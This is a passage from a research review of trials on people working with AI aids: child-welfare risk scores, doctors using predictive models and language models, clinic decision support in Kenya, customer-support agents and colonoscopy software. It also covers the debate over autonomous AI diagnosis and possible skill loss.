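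The effect on investigations of Black children is larger but also uncertain. Among children with below-average scores, Black children were about 43 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when teams could not see the scores. When teams could see them, the difference was about 2 points. Some of the groups compared had only a few dozen Black children. The change was not significant in the version of the test that Grimon and Mills had registered in advance, which uses the full range of scores.

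They offer a model of how a tool could have this effect. Workers combine a noisy impression of a child's risk, m, with what they believe to be the average risk in the child's group, α:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × α + γ × m

The weight γ is the variance in children's true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, γ is one half. Workers who believe that a group's average risk is 60 on some scale, and see a child whose case suggests 20, will then estimate 40. If a tool halves the variance of the noise, γ rises to two-thirds and the estimate falls to about 33. Clearer information about the child therefore reduces the influence of a stereotype about the group. The model assumes that the tool makes workers' impressions clearer, so evidence for that has to come from the trial.

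### Better choices without following the score

Without the tool, teams were about as likely to investigate children with high scores as children with low ones, and this hardly changed when they could see the scores. This rules out the simplest explanation for the fall in injuries, that teams investigated more of the children with high scores.

Teams that saw the score still picked out children in greater danger. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. Among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, the index of later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, although this difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

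Because the children were randomly assigned, the two groups faced the same average danger at the start. If the 70 per cent left alone in the tool group faced 0.06 less danger, the 30 per cent chosen for investigation must have faced about 0.14 more. Yet the investigated children did not suffer more harm afterwards than those in the control group, which suggests that the investigations protected them.

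Grimon and Mills propose that the score helped by changing what teams paid attention to. Without it, someone has to piece together a family's history from scattered records during the discussion. The score condenses that history into a number, so the team can pay more attention to the new allegation and to what has changed since the last one. They can then consider whether a visit would help, which is a different question from how likely the child is to be removed from home. Among children with the highest score, 30 per cent had been investigated within the previous year.

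Suppose two families both score 18. In one, an investigator visited last month and the caller is repeating an old complaint. In the other, a parent who had been sober for two years has started drinking again. Both children are at high risk, as their scores indicate, but a new investigation is likely to achieve more in the second family. A team that noticed this would make a better choice without investigating more high-scoring children overall.

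The teams' discussion notes provide some evidence for this account. With the tool, the share of cases in which the notes mentioned siblings, other children or custody rose from 59 to 63 per cent (p = 0.059). The share with words about timing or change, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 per cent (p = 0.039). A statistical model that sorted the notes into 131 topics could also predict whether a team had seen the score, but only slightly better than chance (AUC of about 0.55).

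These changes are small and do not show that the tool freed any attention. Seeing a score based on family history might simply remind teams to discuss that history. Discussions were no shorter on average, so if the tool saved time on searching, teams spent it on something else. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they cannot rule out a general reminder effect, in which displaying almost any number would have helped. A trial could separate these explanations by giving some teams a written summary of the family's past and others only a prompt to consider it.

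The tool helped mainly in difficult cases, as one would expect if it relieved overloaded workers. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations when the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and did not fall in other cases. The pattern was similar for long discussions and for children with a recent hospital visit. But these children also experienced more harm to begin with, so a better decision could prevent more of it.

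The trial does not show whether the tool complements skill or substitutes for it, because teams decided together and the study does not compare stronger and weaker workers. The tool did not substitute for expert labour, since discussions took as long as before and there were just as many investigations.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

To find out whether there was a team gain, the researchers also needed to know how the algorithm would have done by itself. The law ruled out a trial of this, so Grimon and Mills used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. The workers' choices had little relation to the score, so for every 100 children the two methods would divide them roughly as follows:

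| Who would investigate | Children | Outcome used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | What actually happened |
| Neither | 49 | What actually happened |
| Only the workers | 21 | What actually happened, as if cancelling the investigation would do no harm |
| Only the algorithm | 21 | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit from being investigated |

Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped the last group, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. They did not let any child's harm fall below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits.

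This is a best case for the algorithm because it counts the benefit of every useful investigation the algorithm adds and assumes no harm from those it cancels. That assumption is almost certainly too generous. Better choices could reduce injuries only if investigations prevent harm, and in that case some of the 21 children whose investigations the algorithm cancelled would have been worse off.

Even so, workers with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm's best case if an investigation reduces harm by less than 1 standard deviation, and about equally well if it reduces harm by more. That threshold is high, since children in foster care differ from other children by only about half a standard deviation on the index. The difference between the workers and the algorithm was never large enough to rule out chance. The tool's effect on the workers' results has a 90 per cent confidence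 interval from 0.01 to 0.09 standard deviations, so an algorithm that reduced harm by 0.03 could be better or worse than workers with the tool.

A team gain is therefore likely but unproven. The trial gives good evidence that workers did better with the tool than without it, and the comparison with the algorithm suggests that they also did better than it would have alone. Grimon and Mills go further in their abstract and present this advantage over automation as a finding. Even if real, the advantage is over one simple formula that ignores the allegation and predicts removal rather than injury. Workers might add less to software that could read the caller's account.

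A less drastic policy would be to require an investigation whenever a child scores 20. When teams worked without the tool, the children with this score whom they did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the rule might have protected some of them. When teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1, which suggests that they were already finding most of the children whom the rule would have helped. Letting the score decide every case would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers chose to investigate, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to them any further.

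### Supervisors in Northampton County

In a second trial, decisions followed the score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a tool in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, and supervisors randomly received a risk score alongside the usual records.

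Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and had little effect on the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that access widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. The supervisors kept their discretion, and Baron told StateScoop that the tool nudges them and their workers to pay particular attention to a family but leaves the decision to them.

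Part of the difference from Colorado is probably due to the kind of decision being made. The Colorado teams had to choose whether to open an investigation, and the law tied that choice to the allegation, which was not used to calculate the score. They also had little capacity to investigate more families. A supervisor deciding how closely to look at a case can respond to a high score by arranging extra help, and has less reason to disregard the score.

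The prediction also matches the Northampton decisions more closely. According to Baron, a high score there means the child is very likely to be removed from home within two years, and removal is one of the agency's options. A family's long history may be a poor reason to investigate a trivial complaint, but a good reason to offer services or examine the case more carefully. Working in a group may matter too, because the Colorado teams had to discuss their reasons and decide unanimously. Neither trial varied these features, so these explanations are untested.

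Fewer later reports are a good sign, and services may have made homes safer. But extra foster placements could reduce reports even without any improvement at home, because children in foster care are away from the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might otherwise have reported. The trial leaves open whether the extra placements were good for the children and whether there was a team gain.

### When workers ignore the score

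Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied how teams talk about such a tool in another Colorado county, Douglas. They analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a similar 20-point score and randomly given some teams access to it.

Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. This is often reasonable, because a team learns little from a middle score that it would not have assumed anyway. In Douglas County, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal within two years, while a child with a score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance.

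Workers also discounted scores that conflicted with their own view of a case, saying that the tool relied too heavily on history or particular risk factors and lacked context. It did lack context, and the Colorado trial suggests that workers can use what the score leaves out. But a team that accepts the score only when it matches their own judgment cannot use it to discover their mistakes. Eiermann and colleagues found no opposition to the tool on principle, but they found only two cases in which workers changed their decision in response to a high score. They argue that discounting conflicting scores limits how much such tools can achieve.

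These transcripts are compatible with the larger Colorado trial. Seeing a score could lead workers to discuss custody or a recent change in the family without anyone saying they had changed their mind, and researchers looking for explicit reversals would miss this. The differences Grimon and Mills found in the notes were also only about 4 percentage points, far too small to detect reliably in 207 cases. But the Douglas County workers were still getting used to the tool, and the full trial there found only modest effects. Grimon and Mills note that the pandemic disrupted that trial, which was too small to detect effects on the children themselves.

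## Physicians diagnosing with predictive models and language models

Emergency doctors, much like the social workers, must choose which of many people to investigate further. A patient with chest pain and nausea may have a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack, or only acid reflux. To be certain, a cardiologist has to thread an instrument into the arteries and inject dye, which costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. But a patient who goes home with an undetected blockage may die.

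### Testing the wrong patients for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019; published in a journal in 2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a predictive model to check whether doctors test the right people. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained the model on two-thirds of the records to predict test results from what was on file when the doctor decided whether to test. In the remaining third, they used the model only to find possible mistakes, and judged whether the doctors had been wrong by what later happened to the patients.

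The tests cost $89,714 per year of life saved on average, which looked worthwhile, but 62 per cent of them cost more than $150,000 per year of life because doctors were testing many patients whose risk was predictably low. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. Over the next 30 days, these patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which guidelines call for testing, and a third of those problems were fatal.

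Financial incentives alone cannot easily explain both mistakes. In a simplified version of the paper's model, where the test is always right, a doctor should test whenever

probability of a blockage > c / (t − s)

Here c is the cost of the test, t is the benefit of treating a blockage and s is the cost of the treatment. A doctor who earns a fee for testing acts as though c were smaller, which lowers the threshold, say from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the doctor estimates risk accurately, some patients with a 1.5 per cent risk will be tested needlessly, but nobody with a 10 per cent risk will go untested. A doctor who tests low-risk patients needlessly and also fails to test high-risk ones must be misjudging the risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors seem to use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

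Differences in testing between shifts provided a further check, since patients could not choose a shift by how often its staff tested. Overall, patients who came during high-testing shifts did no better. But among patients the model rated high-risk, those who came during the highest-testing shifts were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of 32 per cent.

These results support redirecting doctors' judgement more than replacing it. The model had no electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for most patients. Where the researchers could add one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of patients, including all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. The doctors had contextual information that the model lacked, and a hospital that followed the original model's predictions would have tested some people unnecessarily.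 But many of the untested high-risk patients never had an ECG, even though it is cheap and harmless, so their doctors had probably not considered a heart attack.

In a 2023 talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer proposed cutting tests for predictably low-risk patients and giving some of those tests to high-risk patients who now go untested. Paying doctors to test less would not achieve this, because doctors on low-testing shifts tested fewer high-risk patients as well as fewer low-risk ones. But no doctor in the study saw the model's predictions, so the study cannot show whether doctors would act on them.

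### GPT-4 and fifty physicians

Physicians can question a language model about almost any case. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps. In late 2023 they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All the physicians could use ordinary references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

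The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. When the researchers put the cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92 per cent. There was no team gain, since physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Fifteen of the 19 points were for listing possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and a physician in a hurry may know the answer without writing that down. GPT-4's score came from only three attempts at the six cases, and its lead over the unaided physicians could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

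Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians asked GPT-4 the wrong questions. The researchers had refined their own prompt in advance, while the physicians had no training, and 9 of the 25 with access to the model had used such a chatbot at most once before. The physicians may also have anchored, meaning that they settled on a diagnosis early and looked only for evidence that supported it. Or they may have read a better answer and rejected it, as the radiologists did when they gave an algorithm's predictions too little weight. The trial's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but later researchers changed some of the conditions.

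### Changing the tool, the training and the order of work

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) removed most of the need for skilful prompting by giving GPT-4 a standing instruction to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on any disagreement. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 physicians worked on the same six written cases as in the earlier trial. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could then revise.

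Physicians who saw the analysis first averaged 85 per cent. The others averaged 75 per cent before seeing it and 82 per cent afterwards. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either assisted group. The new design seems to have closed most of the gap between physicians and GPT-4, but physicians using GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. Because there was no separate control group, some of the rise from 75 to 82 per cent may have come from taking a second look. The physicians were also more used to chatbots than those in the earlier trial.

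The order of work mattered most for the final diagnosis and next steps. On these, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored about 9 points higher than those who saw it second. One reason may be that the model anchored on the physicians' answers, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of cases where physicians had entered their answers first, the model's list included all three of their diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when its analysis came first. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

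Researchers at LUMS, a university in Lahore, Pakistan, trained 58 physicians to use language models and then tested their diagnostic reasoning. According to the university, physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71 per cent, against 43 per cent for those with conventional resources. Both groups had received the training, according to the abstract of *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, so the trial shows that the model helped trained physicians, but not how much the training contributed to that benefit.

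Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan whose participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted it, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower than the other group.

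Physicians can also reject good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy on written questions from 71 to 83 per cent with a model's help, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. But when a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer only 64 per cent of the time.

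The physicians were more likely to accept the model's advice when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. With a citation, the share who accepted a needed correction rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but the share who resisted a wrong answer fell from 92 to 35 per cent. Because the 57-point loss is larger than the 43-point gain, on these figures citations improve accuracy only if cases where the model could correct a physician are at least 1.3 times as common as cases where it could mislead one. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have seen support for answers they already believed.

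A newer model did not remove the problem. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested 101 American generalist physicians on cases reconstructed from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. A plan lost marks for leaving out a useful action or including a harmful one, and it lost more marks for more dangerous errors.

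The physicians did modestly better when they could use AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Some never opened the chatbot, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it. Longer conversations did not lead to better plans, which is weak evidence against poor prompting as the main explanation. Many physicians left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made.

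If the physicians had included all of GPT-5.4's suggestions, their plans would have outscored both what they wrote and what GPT-5.4 had told them. The physicians must therefore have thought of useful things that GPT-5.4 missed, so a team gain was possible. However, this calculation compares them with GPT-5.4 as they used it, not with the best AI system available. The scoring also rewards thoroughness. The automated grader often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it, and many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up.

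Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial by Goh and others in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

There are signs that language models substitute for skill. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases, and their top diagnosis was correct 77.5 per cent of the time with a model and 32.4 per cent without. Most of the trials among qualified physicians found much smaller gains. Everett and colleagues also found that the model mainly eliminated very low scores. But the students had different cases from the physicians, and low scores can come from hard cases as well as weak doctors. Comparisons of trainees and qualified physicians within a single trial provide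 only weak evidence. Goh and colleagues estimated a gain of 3 points for trainees and 0.5 for fully qualified physicians, and neither figure differs reliably from zero.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

All of those trials used written cases, but Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a language model in the care of real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes as a clinician types them and offers advice without being prompted. The users are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care in place of physicians.

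*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool over about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The company that deployed the tool had to actively encourage clinicians to use it before it achieved these reductions.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later randomised trial that tested whether AI Consult improved patients' recovery. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly chose which clinical officers would have AI Consult, which by then ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by an expert panel.

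| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 51 | 52 |
| Patients in the analysis | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 17 | 14 |
| Median consultation | 11 min | 11 min |

Treatment failures were slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with it (confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The adjustment matters because some clinics had far more patients in one group. In Kawangware, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, while at the Pipeline clinic only 90 of 675 did. If patients at clinics like Kawangware were more likely to fail treatment anyway, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevented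 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The benefit is therefore unlikely to be large, though a small one is quite possible.

The records improved more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds that they approved were 74 per cent higher for the recorded diagnosis and 71 per cent higher for the treatment plan. An officer can copy a good plan into the notes without carrying it out, so better records may not mean better care. The tool also had little room to improve the main outcome, because many patients would have recovered whatever the officer did and treatment failed for only about 2 per cent.

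The officers often discounted the tool's advice. The experts also examined 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers fully followed the advice in 20 per cent of these cases, partly followed it in 57 per cent and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts considered the officer's choice justified in just 28 per cent. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient and was associated with a saving of 15 cents on antibiotics. Consultations were no shorter, so there is no sign that it substituted for expert labour.

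### The argument for autonomous diagnosis

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that if doctors with AI often do worse than AI alone, perhaps they should leave five tasks to AI: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. In their view, AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at all five, and once it is consistently better, human corrections make its decisions worse. They also expect physicians' skills to decline as they rely on AI. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler repeated the argument in September in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

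Emanuel explains in the trade magazine Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that as AI becomes more accurate, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be wrong. If the AI is right in 999 of 1,000 cases, a doctor who corrects its single mistake but wrongly overrides two correct answers makes the results worse. If it is right in only 900, a doctor who corrects half of its 100 mistakes can wrongly override up to 50 correct answers, nearly 6 per cent of them, without making the results worse.

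But a less accurate doctor with contextual information can still improve on the AI, as the Colorado social workers may have improved on their score. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study also had useful ideas that GPT-5.4 missed.

The argument also assumes that AI would have the information it needs. In the written cases, a clinician had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to record. Goh and colleagues gave this as a reason not to let GPT-4 diagnose patients unsupervised. The heart-attack model shows how much missing information can matter, since a single ECG lowered its risk estimate for almost everyone.

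Real hospital cases provide somewhat stronger evidence for AI. In a study by Brodeur and others (*Science*, 2026), one of OpenAI's models assessed 76 emergency patients. According to the medical journal publisher JMIR, two doctors who did not know which assessments came from the model rated its assessments at least as good as those of attending physicians at every stage. Its lead was greatest at triage, when the least information was available. JMIR describes the study as a proof of concept because the model gave second opinions at set points and emergency doctors decide more than the diagnosis.

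Someone other than a physician could gather some of the missing information. Prasad, an oncologist, similarly argues that a nurse or general doctor can comfort patients as well as a specialist can. A nurse could examine and talk to the patient while AI makes the diagnosis. This arrangement would still rely on human observation but would not involve a physician, and none of the trials described here tested it.

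Unfamiliar cases are a more difficult problem. When Wu and colleagues changed case details that specialists agreed should make no difference to the advice, every model they tested did worse. Models could also do worse when a patient describes an ordinary illness in an unusual way. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were good at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones. This is consistent with the triage result, because a model can perform poorly against an answer key and still outperform doctors who have equally little information.

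Even an accurate system would need someone to answer for its mistakes. epocrates, a medical reference service, points out that liability and regulation are built around a supervising human and that insurers have no category for care without a clinician. These obstacles make autonomous AI harder to use, but they aren't evidence that it would give worse care, and governments could change the rules. epocrates also reports that one of the essay's four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

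John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients may well feel that way, but chest pain is an awkward example because Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that it is one of the symptoms doctors give too much weight.

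Sumant Ranji, a physician who also worked on the study by Wu and colleagues, gives a stronger reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Ranji argues that doing better on measurable steps such as diagnosis does not necessarily make patients healthier, and that much of the evidence for AI comes from simulated patients. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which records improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

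That trial weakens the case for trusting test scores, but it is not direct evidence against autonomous AI, because the clinical officers made the decisions. They often did not follow good advice, so Emanuel could blame them rather than the AI. Where no doctor is available, the alternative to AI may be no care at all. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37 per cent of the cases Wu and colleagues used, compared with 3 to 25 per cent for the main models they tested.

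To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the health of patients whom AI treats alone with that of patients whose physicians use it. Simulations after the Kenyan trial suggested that a primary care trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

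## Technical-support agents and endoscopists: first gains and later skill

Most of the physicians' trials lasted a few hours, too short to show whether people learn from an aid or come to depend on it. Longer records exist for customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions in typed chats that last about 40 minutes. From late 2020, the company gave some agents a program built on an early GPT model. The program read the chat and suggested replies and technical documents, which only the agent could see. Agents followed 38 per cent of the suggestions on average.

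Agents could use the tool only after a three-hour training session. Just two people ran these sessions, and the company had bought a limited number of licences, so agents on the same team started in different months. This allowed the researchers to estimate the tool's effect, β, with an equation of this form:

output = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × (1 if the agent has the tool)

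The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the tool.

| | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 min | −3.7 min |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |

Managers chose who went to training, and the agents they chose were already better than those who never got the tool. Without the adjustment for each agent's usual level and experience, the estimated gain would have been 24 per cent. The results of a small randomised pilot are somewhat reassuring. The researchers could identify only the 22 pilot agents who received the tool, but those agents improved by about as much as the other agents who got it.

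The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 per cent more issues per hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and the share of issues they resolved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. The tool was therefore a substitute for skill. As with the insurance advisers, some of this narrowing could be luck evening out, because the researchers ranked agents on their results shortly before they got the tool. But the same pattern appears when they group agents by experience, which luck does not affect. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not have it.

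Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12 per cent fewer hours of work. Customers also asked to speak to a manager almost a quarter less often. By this measure the tool also substitutes for expert labour, unless better service leads more customers to ask for help.

### Habits copied from the best agents

The developers trained the program on past chats, each labelled with how long it took, whether the agent solved the problem, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. Good agents do many things that nobody has written down as rules. For example, they often ask more questions before deciding what is wrong, which takes longer at first but avoids time spent on the wrong problem. A model trained on examples can learn these habits and suggest them to new agents.

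The agents' wording fits this explanation. Among agents with the tool, the similarity between the chats of high-skilled and low-skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning, and low-skilled agents changed their wording more. But this is weak evidence of learning, because agents who paste in the same suggestions will sound alike even if they have learned nothing.

With the tool, agents' chats became about 10 per cent shorter for the most common topics, 14 per cent shorter for moderately rare ones, and 11 per cent shorter for the rarest, on which the model had few training examples. Among topics that were equally common overall, agents saved the most time on those they had handled least often. The tool was therefore most useful for problems that were covered in the model's training data but unfamiliar to the agent.

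The best agents had little to gain from suggestions based on their own habits. The quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them or because they accepted adequate replies instead of writing better ones. They increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though it brought them no measurable benefit. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

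If the best agents write fewer original replies, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this yet. Agents who joined later, and so started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones had. They also ask whether companies should pay workers for the data they supply. Bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's pay and depended on measures such as chats per hour. Managers said companies often raise the targets when too many agents reach them. If colleagues caught up by using a top agent's methods, that agent could therefore lose a bonus.

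### Kenyan business owners

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment in which stronger performers gained more. According to Columbia Business School, the team recruited 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the rest received standard business-training guides. Over about two and a half months, the assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15 per cent better.

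Here the aid complemented skill. Regression to the mean cannot explain the result, because it would affect both randomly chosen halves equally. The comparison does not show that weaker owners would have done better with no help at all, because the other half had the guides.

Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but stronger owners more often chose advice that suited their circumstances. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can cost money without fixing the business's problems. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites similar results from a university debating competition and from maths lessons, where more able students gained more from AI. MIT has disowned a widely cited 2024 paper that reported this pattern among materials scientists, stating that it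 had no confidence in the data (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025).

The support agents needed less skill to choose well than shopkeepers do. Their tool had learned from the best agents in the same job, and it suggested specific replies to each problem. An agent who sends a bad suggestion usually finds out within minutes, for instance when the customer still can't log in. A shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait weeks for the result and still can't easily tell whether the price cut caused it.

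### Support agents during outages

The support tool sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents performed without it. During outages, agents who had used the tool for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it, but after three months of use they were clearly faster. This suggests that they had learned something from using it.

The improvement in speed during outages appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. They may have learned by trying unfamiliar replies and seeing how customers reacted. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the close followers may simply have been quicker learners.

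The size of the effect is uncertain. Compared with chats before the tool was introduced, chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter when it was working and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages. Agents are unlikely to have benefited more from the tool when it was unavailable, so the chats during outages probably differed in some other way. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, and a faster agent may not have solved the customer's problem.

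### Polish and Norwegian colonoscopies

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the centres used it on randomly chosen days. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

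| | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to the software become less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using such software.

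The bottom row of the table casts doubt on this explanation. Endoscopists using the software found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although a review of 20 randomised trials found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the endoscopists had lost so much skill or attention that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study had no comparison with centres that had not adopted AI, which might have settled this.

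The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres with time to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and patients examined without AI were slightly younger than before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences between patients. They also had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking, so they cannot rule out that busier doctors hurried.

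Five women among the endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The women's earlier rate was unusually high, so part of their fall may be a return to normal.

*Augmentation or erosion?* identified the Polish study as the only direct clinical evidence of skill loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial and did not find it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

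| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

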